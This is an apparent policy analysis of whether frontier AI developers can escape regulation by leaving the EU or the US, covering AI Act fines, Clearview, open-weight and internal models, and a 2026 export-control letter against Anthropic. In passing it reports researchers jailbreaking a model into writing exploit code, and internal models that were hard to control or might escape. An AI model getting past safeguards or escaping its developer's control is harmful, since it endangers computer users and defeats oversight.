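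Developers have not visibly left the United States since then. The largest sites are still American, even though California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws. This is a weak test of whether regulation drives developers abroad, because those laws mostly require them to publish information and report incidents, which costs little compared with a data centre. It also cannot show whether state laws push developers into other states, since they were already building outside California for land and power. The main foreign project, in Abu Dhabi, has the federal government's support, so it is hard to call it an escape from regulation.

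Heavier burdens on data centres themselves could have a clearer effect. Faivre and Cen warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that taxes on electricity or water might lead companies to look for the lowest rates, and even to move computation offshore. They report that Virginia's legislature has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Virginia has seven of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. If companies respond as manufacturers did to clean-air rules, they will keep these sites and build more of their new ones in other states.

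Such choices matter more because compute is growing so fast. If the world's compute continued to grow 3.3-fold a year, today's compute would be less than a tenth of the total in two years. Even so, Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will lose little of its share. It puts about 5% of the world's compute in Europe in 2031, 15% in China and 11% in other countries. That leaves about 69% in the United States, close to its share of the chips installed since 2022.

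## Withdrawing from a market: what access to customers is worth

The European Union has few frontier chips and none of the big American developers' head offices, but its 450 million residents are customers those developers want. The EU can therefore set conditions for selling to them, and a company that rejects the conditions must give up those sales. American agencies had similar leverage over Binance, which had no American headquarters but needed the business of its American trading firms. The EU's leverage depends on how much its customers are worth to a developer and whether the danger comes from a product sold in Europe.

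### What the AI Act requires of foreign developers

The AI Act applies to any company that offers an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The Act also covers foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the EU, as 高 (2026) points out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. An example would be a Texan firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Lyon.

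Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built the model, give technical information to companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

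A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before offering a model there, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives officials somebody within their jurisdiction to question but not much to seize, because the representative can be a small firm that does this work for a fee.

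The AI Omnibus, an EU law that took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but not the duties on general-purpose models or the AI Office's powers (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The table shows the position in December 2026.

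| Rule | Start date | In force now? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
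| Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7%. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus also put the AI Office in sole charge of products that a company builds on its own model. That should make it harder for a developer to play national regulators off against each other over a product such as ChatGPT.

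The AI Office began with one of its milder enforcement measures. On 24 August 2026 it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the office had been very cooperative until then, but now expects developers to have their documents ready and their representative in place. His firm represents developers, so he has seen the change directly, but he also profits when companies take these requirements seriously.

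The office's staff is small for the job. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National governments, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

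### A fine compared with the loss of the market

There is little public data on where developers earn their money. Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), which cites the company's IPO filing. The EU's share must be smaller, since that third also includes Britain, Japan, India and every other foreign market. Counting users would be misleading. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, but businesses bring in most of its revenue.

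Older technology companies suggest how large Europe's share of revenue might become. Meta took roughly 23% of its 2024 revenue from Europe, and Google's parent company took about 29% from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The table below therefore uses two assumed EU shares, 10% and 20%. The figure for Anthropic's 2025 revenue is from Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026), and the figure for OpenAI's is from capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The last row combines Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, from Sacra's *Anthropic*, with a fourth quarter assumed to match the third.

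| | Worldwide revenue | Maximum fine (3%) | One year's EU sales at 10% | One year's EU sales at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $138 million | $459 million | $917 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $392 million | $1.3 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Anthropic, 2026 (projected) | $50.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

Leaving costs more than the fine in every row. A developer that gets more than 3% of its sales from the EU loses more revenue in one year away than it would pay under the largest fine. Companies care more about profit than revenue, and if the developer keeps half of each sale after paying to run the model, the threshold rises to 6%. That is still probably below the EU's share. The developer also loses EU sales in every later year, and leaving does not cancel a fine for what it did before it left.

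The fine may be too small to change what a developer does. The Commission calculates it from the previous financial year's revenue, and developers are growing so fast that this figure understates what they can afford. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, the company would earn the largest fine the Commission could impose on it today in about 18 hours. OpenAI, with third-quarter revenue of $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), would need less than four days. If a safety measure would delay a major release by a month, a developer that cared only about money would release the model without it and pay the fine.

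An order to take a model off the European market is a much stronger sanction, since it can cost a developer all the sales in the last two columns. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists restricting market access among the powers that took effect in August. A developer might defy the order and serve Europeans from abroad, which Lancieri and colleagues would call evasion. That would be difficult for Anthropic, because about 47% of its 2025 sales went through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google. Those companies have data centres, staff and large revenues in Europe, which they would be unlikely to risk for one supplier.

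Even this sanction can cost a developer no more than the European market is worth to it. Anthropic would presumably spend $200 million on testing if the Commission asked, to keep $5 billion in yearly sales. But if the Commission asked it to withhold worldwide a model that brought in half its revenue, it would leave Europe instead. In most cases it could more easily withhold the model only from Europeans and sell it to everyone else.

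### Do European rules spread?

Whether a company takes that option determines how much the EU can change outside its borders. The law professor Anu Bradford calls it the "Brussels effect" when companies or governments elsewhere voluntarily adopt European rules. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the AI Act, then a draft, would have this effect. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies also offer the compliant product in other countries, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments pass similar laws.

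They expected a *de facto* effect to be likelier under five conditions:

- The market is large and multinational companies serve much of it, so that leaving is expensive.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' on at least some points. Otherwise companies would have nothing to change abroad.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying when compliance makes the product dearer or slightly worse.
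- Running a compliant and a non-compliant version side by side costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

The last condition depends largely on the stage of development at which the two versions diverge. A developer may have to train two models if a rule affects the choice of training data, but if the rule only requires a label on the finished image, the developer can switch the label on just for users in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to extend European standards abroad for some high-risk products, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, and thought they might do so for foundation models, an older name for general-purpose models. They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, with China more likely to do so than the United States.

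Several large developers have agreed to follow EU standards, and some other governments have adopted similar rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of high-impact systems similar to the EU's high-risk category and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. California now requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, much as the European code does, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. But several developers had published such frameworks before the code existed, so Europe and the American states may both have copied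 the companies.

The prediction about high-risk products has not really been tested, because the EU postponed the rules for them before they took effect. The Commission said the main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This suggests that the third condition, regulatory capacity, was weaker than Siegmann and Anderljung thought when they described it as high. The fifth condition also looks weaker for general-purpose AI than for medical devices, because companies have repeatedly found it practical to release a product everywhere except Europe.

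### What companies did under pressure

OpenAI made the best-known threat to leave. In May 2023, while the European Parliament was adding rules for general-purpose models to the draft AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, publicly compared the threat to blackmail. Two days after his London remarks, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

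OpenAI's threat to withdraw seems to have achieved little. The company had already been lobbying more quietly. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* the next month that it had argued in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk, and the final Act does not automatically treat them that way. France, Germany and Italy also pressed for lighter rules in late 2023, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. Pressure from these governments, which had votes on the law and companies to defend, probably mattered more than the chance of losing ChatGPT.

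By then OpenAI had already withdrawn from Italy in response to a real order and made changes to return. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order for OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because the company had no clear legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then published a list of conditions, and OpenAI met enough of them to return on 28 April. It published more information about its use of data, let people object to training on their data and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

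One national regulator, using a general privacy law, got a leading developer to change its product in four weeks. The changes cost little, which made it easy for OpenAI to comply. In December 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI challenged the fine in court and said it was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned, which puts that revenue at less than €1 million. Past revenue alone would not have justified staying in Italy. OpenAI presumably stayed because it expected far more revenue later and because leaving one EU country over privacy law would have raised doubts about whether it would remain in the other 26.

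Meta has been more willing to hold products back. In June 2024 it postponed launching its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. The next month it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, withheld rights to the multimodal versions from people living in the EU and companies based there. Meta launched a limited version of the assistant in Europe in March 2025, but the licence for Llama 4, released a few weeks later, contained the same exclusion.

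This cost Meta little. It gave the Llama models away, so it lost no sales by refusing them to Europeans, and its advertising business in Europe carried on as before. Exit costs apply to each product separately, and a company may face a very high cost for one service and almost none for another. Withholding a free model can even help a company politically. In September 2024 Meta organised an open letter, also signed by Spotify and Ericsson, warning that inconsistent regulation would leave Europe behind in AI, and the absence of Meta's models supported that argument.

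The disputes that led to these delays and suspensions were mostly about privacy law, since the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had not yet taken effect. They show that a developer would rather change or delay a product than leave Europe altogether. But none involved a demand that would have cost a developer a large part of its worldwide revenue.

### Clearview AI: nothing in Europe to lose

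Clearview AI shows what happens when a company has no European business to protect. The New York company has copied tens of billions of photographs from the internet and uses them to identify faces, mainly for American police forces and government agencies. The photographs include many Europeans who never agreed to this, and European privacy law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

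| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the first decision | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU penalties come to €95.7 million. The authorities also ordered Clearview to stop collecting photographs of their residents, and Italy told it to appoint a representative in the EU. After the Dutch decision, Clearview said that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. The Austrian privacy group noyb reviewed the cases in October 2025 and reported that Clearview had ignored the EU authorities and that they had found no way to make it obey.

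Clearview was probably right about enforcement. Its assets are in the United States, where courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. A European authority can normally seize a bank account in Europe or intercept what European customers owe, but Clearview has no accounts or customers there. It had already left Europe, so it had almost nothing more to lose there. It had once given trial accounts to some European police forces, but it lost little by giving those up.

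Regulators have since looked for others they can penalise. The Dutch authority warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview would face fines, and said it would examine whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. If prosecutors took it up, the managers could be arrested when they travelled to Europe. China had this kind of pressure over Manus's founders, though here it works only on people who want to visit Europe.

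The British case has gone furthest in court. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine, ruling that the British regulator had no power over a company that served only foreign law enforcement. Two years later a higher tribunal reversed that ruling, holding that a private company cannot escape British privacy law just because its clients are foreign governments. It sent the rest of Clearview's appeal back for a decision. The reversal widened the law's reach but gave the regulator no new way to collect the £7.5 million fine in New York.

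Americans have obtained more from Clearview than Europeans have, because American courts could enforce their rulings against the company. Its conduct was much the same on both continents. In 2022 it settled a case in Illinois by agreeing not to sell its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved another settlement, which gives the people in the photographs a claim to 23% of the company's value, a share then estimated at about $52 million.

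A frontier developer is in a very different position from Clearview as long as it sells in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic have Irish subsidiaries, European staff, and European customers who owe them money. A developer that gave up all of these would look much more like Clearview.

### Services that Europeans can reach from abroad

Users can get around a ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location by routing their traffic through another country. To measure the effect of Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for VPNs and use of Tor, another tool for avoiding blocks, rose at the same time, which suggests that many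 of the programmers found a way around the ban within days.

This weakens the protection that a ban gives residents, but it does less to protect the developer's income. A student can use a VPN, but a large bank needs a contract, an invoice and a supplier its lawyers approve of. Sacra reports that 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026 came from customers who each brought in at least $100,000. Few of those in Europe would buy from a supplier that the Commission had excluded. A developer that sells mainly to businesses would therefore lose most of its EU revenue by officially leaving the EU, even if many individuals kept using its models.

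### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can copy their published weights. Once people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw the model. Meta's licence made it unlawful for a company in Munich to build on Llama's multimodal versions, but it could not stop anyone there from downloading a copy that someone else had posted.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model's weights from Hugging Face and run it themselves, or use it through another company.

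The developer of such a model may also earn very little in Europe. Kimi K3 is a large open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026. Sacra notes that it is offered by Fireworks, an American company that runs models for other businesses. A European customer of Fireworks need not pay Moonshot directly. If the Commission excluded Moonshot, the company would lose some revenue and reputation, but the model would remain in use.

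Regulators can also target the companies that host models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the weights would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips, so most people will have to use the model through a cloud provider. European authorities can regulate cloud providers that operate in Europe. Regulating them becomes less useful as smaller models improve, because people can run those on their own machines, and it never helps against a criminal who runs a model outside the EU.

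### Models that a developer keeps to itself

A developer can also build a dangerous model without offering it to anyone. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the stronger models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

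These companies are holding models back out of caution, and neither has suggested that it wants to avoid European rules. But the Commission's power comes from market access, and whatever the developer's motive, the Commission cannot threaten to keep a product out of Europe if the developer has no plans to sell it there. The model could still harm Europeans, for example if it escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in several countries.

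The AI Act mostly does not cover unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The preamble adds that the Act's duties should not apply to purely internal uses, provided that they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If Anthropic used an unreleased model to plan experiments, the exception would probably cover it. If the same model generated training data for the next public version of Claude, the Commission could argue that it was essential to a product on sale in Europe.

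Officials also struggle to learn what happens inside a laboratory on another continent. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

The EU could try to use the products that developers do sell as leverage, by amending the Act so that a company may offer Claude or ChatGPT in Europe only if it also reports on its stronger unreleased models. A developer would probably accept a reporting requirement, since reporting costs little compared with what it earns in Europe. It would be less likely to accept a European veto over its research, because a more capable internal model might be worth more than all its European sales.

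Developers cannot give up customers altogether, at least for now. Sacra puts the payments Anthropic must make in the year from September 2026 at $69.8 billion, mostly for computing. At its third-quarter rate, the company would take in about $68 billion over the same period. It has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, but without customers that would cover only about two years of payments at this rate. A developer could, however, earn money from an internal model without selling access to it, for instance by using the model to design a drug and then licensing the drug. European regulators would examine the drug but have no obvious reason to examine the model.

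American law could regulate internal models more directly, because the laboratories are in the United States. For example, the suspension orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act would cover development and internal use even if the developer had no customers for the model.

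## Government orders that stop a developer from leaving

No frontier developer has tried to leave the United States, so nobody knows exactly how the federal government would respond. The government can make it a crime to take chips, money or model weights out of the country, so it may not need to pressure founders and buyers after a departure, the way China did with Manus. In June 2026 it used one of these powers against Anthropic for a different purpose, and the company switched off its two most capable models within hours.

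### Why a developer probably could not leave

The fullest argument that developers are stuck is Woodruff's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2026. Woodruff considers a developer that moves abroad to escape the US government's influence completely. Renting from American cloud companies would keep it within that influence, so it would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including model weights. The president can block most of these transfers without asking Congress, and anyone who defied the controls could go to prison.

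The developer also could not move in secret, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about it. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped would be breaking the law too. Woodruff compares the likely reaction to what would happen if Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announced a move to Canada, and expects the president to come under pressure to act immediately.

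The staff could still leave with their own money. But Woodruff thinks a company that left everything else behind would lose its competitive position, unless it was already far ahead. Developers will therefore probably stay for the foreseeable future, and they can't use the threat of leaving to bargain with the federal government. Leicht takes a similar view of Anthropic's bargaining power.

### The two legal powers

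Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department requires licences to export sensitive goods, software and technology. A developer that shipped its own chips from Texas to Norway would be exporting them even if it sold nothing, and the president could change the rules to require a licence if they did not already. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in San Francisco can also count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A foreigner here is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

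Commerce can also restrict a single company without changing the general rules. It sends the company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and requires a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has regularly used such letters to control shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

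The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Woodruff argues that almost any relocation would involve foreign transactions. For example, a developer moving to Paris would have to pay a French landlord.

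| What the developer would take | Power most likely to stop it | Main weakness of that power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | EAR | Does not stop a slow build-up abroad that Washington has approved |
| Money | IEEPA | Needs a threat from abroad |
| Model weights | EAR | No general control exists now, and exemptions might apply |
| Staff | Neither | People can leave with what they know |

The government's power over chips is the most secure, since the United States already restricts their export. Its power over money requires a foreign threat, and the dispute might be mostly domestic. If OpenAI wanted to leave because it disliked a federal safety rule, government lawyers would have to identify such a threat, presumably the danger of a powerful model outside American control. Woodruff thinks this would be enough, because the government and courts have interpreted the requirement broadly. A court had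 recently ruled against President Trump's tariffs, which he had based on the same law, but Woodruff considers that ruling different because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is an outright restriction.

Woodruff also wrote that moving the intellectual property would be illegal. A reader rightly replied that model weights did not seem to be under export control. The Biden-era rule that capped chip exports had also covered some weights, but it is no longer in force. The government could close this gap quickly. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, and the Commerce Department could restrict one developer's weights by letter.

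Two exemptions might help the developer. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the EAR do not cover software that is already widely available. A developer could try to remove its weights from the EAR's coverage by publishing them, but it would then be giving away the model it wanted to take abroad. IEEPA exempts "informational materials" under a provision known as the Berman Amendment, which arguably covers AI models, according to the essay. The government could avoid that argument by relying on the EAR, which have no such exemption.

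The developer could also object on free-speech grounds. In the 1990s the digital-rights group EFF challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises similar concerns. A court might well accept this argument from a researcher who wanted to publish a model. It would probably be less sympathetic to a company moving secret weights to its own servers in another country, because the company would not be trying to communicate anything to anyone.

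Neither power prevents people from leaving the country. One reader pointed out that former Meta and Google DeepMind staff had founded Mistral in France without any American objection. Woodruff agreed that staff could leave, but said they would probably lose their lead without the intellectual property, money and enough chips. The government would also be more likely to react to a mass departure than to a gradual one.

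### Would the government want to stop it?

Woodruff expects the White House, Congress and the public to support blocking a developer from leaving. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and both parties have backed limits on chip exports.

Readers doubted this because the same administration was letting Nvidia sell chips to China and helping companies build data centres in the Middle East. Woodruff accepted that as weak evidence against the argument, but saw important differences. Chip sales keep profits, jobs and tax revenue in the United States, and make other countries depend on American companies. The government can also stop the sales later, but would struggle to bring back a developer that had left.

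Others thought the developer would have nowhere to go, because a host would have to be both rich and independent of the US government. Readers disagreed about whether even Canada qualified. Woodruff replied that a country might become more independent by hosting a developer that built near-human AI, which is one reason the US government would object to a move even to an ally. Another reader thought investment alone ruled out a move, citing 2025 venture capital totals of $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe.

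A slow departure is harder to rule out. One reader argued that over two years or more, where today's chips are matters less than where companies install new ones. Woodruff expects a gradual move to provoke a backlash too, and notes that the abandoned Biden-era rule would have made companies keep at least half their compute in the United States. But the Trump administration supports OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi, so the argument about gradual moves is probably the weakest part of Woodruff's case.

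### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

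After the government learned of Amazon's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter on 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign person use it, anywhere in the world. The department backed the letter with a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

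The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which criticises the order, points out that a sign-up form does not ask for nationality and that users can get around location checks with a VPN.

Foreigners on Anthropic's own staff lost access too, even those in San Francisco. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could shut out researchers needed to fix the problem and make it very hard for American developers to recruit abroad. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought a general rule like this might even make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them. The controls also affected other employers, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access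 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check whether foreign employees could reach the models indirectly through office software.

### Was the letter lawful?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The EAR also allow a licence requirement when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but says Commerce had never used this provision against every foreigner in the world.

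It is less clear whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives an answer, but not the weights or code. Between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department published three opinions under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members thought it lacked that power.

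The government could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers (distillation). The Harvard Law Review essay questions this argument because the deemed-export rule does not cover finished software, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for cyberattacks. That would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

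These doubts would help a departing developer less than they might have helped Anthropic's customers. The letter also covered "sending or taking" the models out of the country, which is much closer to an ordinary export. While the letter was in force, Anthropic could not have moved Fable's weights to a data centre in Europe without a licence. A court could have struck down the restriction on customers and left the restriction on moving the models in place.

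### How it ended

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked, among other things, what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested rival models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to regain permission (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Two of the four, Obernolte and Franklin, proposed the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

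Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, along with approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for a few days Anthropic's foreign researchers could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5.

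Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about ways to bypass their safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic still thought the danger had been small, because every other model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

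Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case ended without a ruling on the letter.

Anthropic's two main statements do not support a report that the company urged others to consider moving abroad, since neither mentions relocation. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a probable misunderstanding and warns that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It also supports a government power to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes closer work with the government. Anthropic's published response was to comply, object and negotiate, though someone at the company may have suggested moving abroad on another occasion.

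Since Anthropic was not trying to leave, the episode tests only part of Woodruff's argument. It strongly supports the claim that the executive can act quickly and alone. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told Congress that such letters do not need other departments' formal approval. Anthropic obeyed the letter the same day, although it disagreed.

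The episode is weaker evidence about how long the government would keep an order in place. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. A leading developer's departure would also damage that confidence, so officials trying to prevent one would have less reason to relent.

### Powers that only Washington can use

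Export controls and IEEPA are federal powers, so California cannot use them to stop a developer from leaving. If OpenAI moved from San Francisco to Austin, it would not be exporting anything. If it moved to Singapore to avoid a California penalty, the federal government might block the move, but for its own reasons. Federal politicians who want to override state AI laws would have little interest in helping enforce them.

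Foreign regulators can expect even less help. If the European Commission fined an American developer and the developer withdrew from Europe, the US government would be more likely to object to the fine than to enforce it, just as it objected to the global minimum tax. American controls can also remove a product from a foreign market against the local regulator's wishes. The June letter cut off every European user of Fable within hours, and Axios reports that losing the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

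A foreign regulator could still benefit indirectly if the US government kept developers' laboratories in the United States, because the developers would be unable to move them to a country with no safety rules. But the regulator would have no say in when the US government used this power or what it asked for in return.

### Why export controls make a poor enforcement pyramid

The June dispute had some features of an enforcement pyramid. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused. The letter followed, and the government eased the restrictions in stages as Anthropic cooperated.

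Kessler also seems to see the power as a way to encourage voluntary cooperation. Ten days before the letter, an executive order had told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme that let developers share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how to make the next developer take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of "benign big guns".

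But a developer can comply only if it knows what officials want. Anthropic says the letter included no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Commerce had no published standard for how resistant a model must be to misuse, and the House members had to ask what would end the restrictions. By contrast, suspension orders under the FRONTIER Act would have to include criteria for release.

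Export controls also miss many safety problems because they regulate only what goes abroad or reaches foreigners. By themselves, they would not stop an American criminal from using a model, or American employees from training a dangerous one in the United States. The letter stopped all use of Fable only because Anthropic lacked reliable identity checks. A developer that had them could obey a future letter by cutting off foreigners and continuing to serve Americans.

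### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Governments can also use national security powers for purposes other than safety. A few months before Commerce acted against Anthropic over weak safeguards, the Pentagon punished the company for refusing to remove restrictions.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

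Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon issued the formal designation, under laws meant to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. A day after the date on the formal notice, a senior Pentagon official was still negotiating with Anthropic and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

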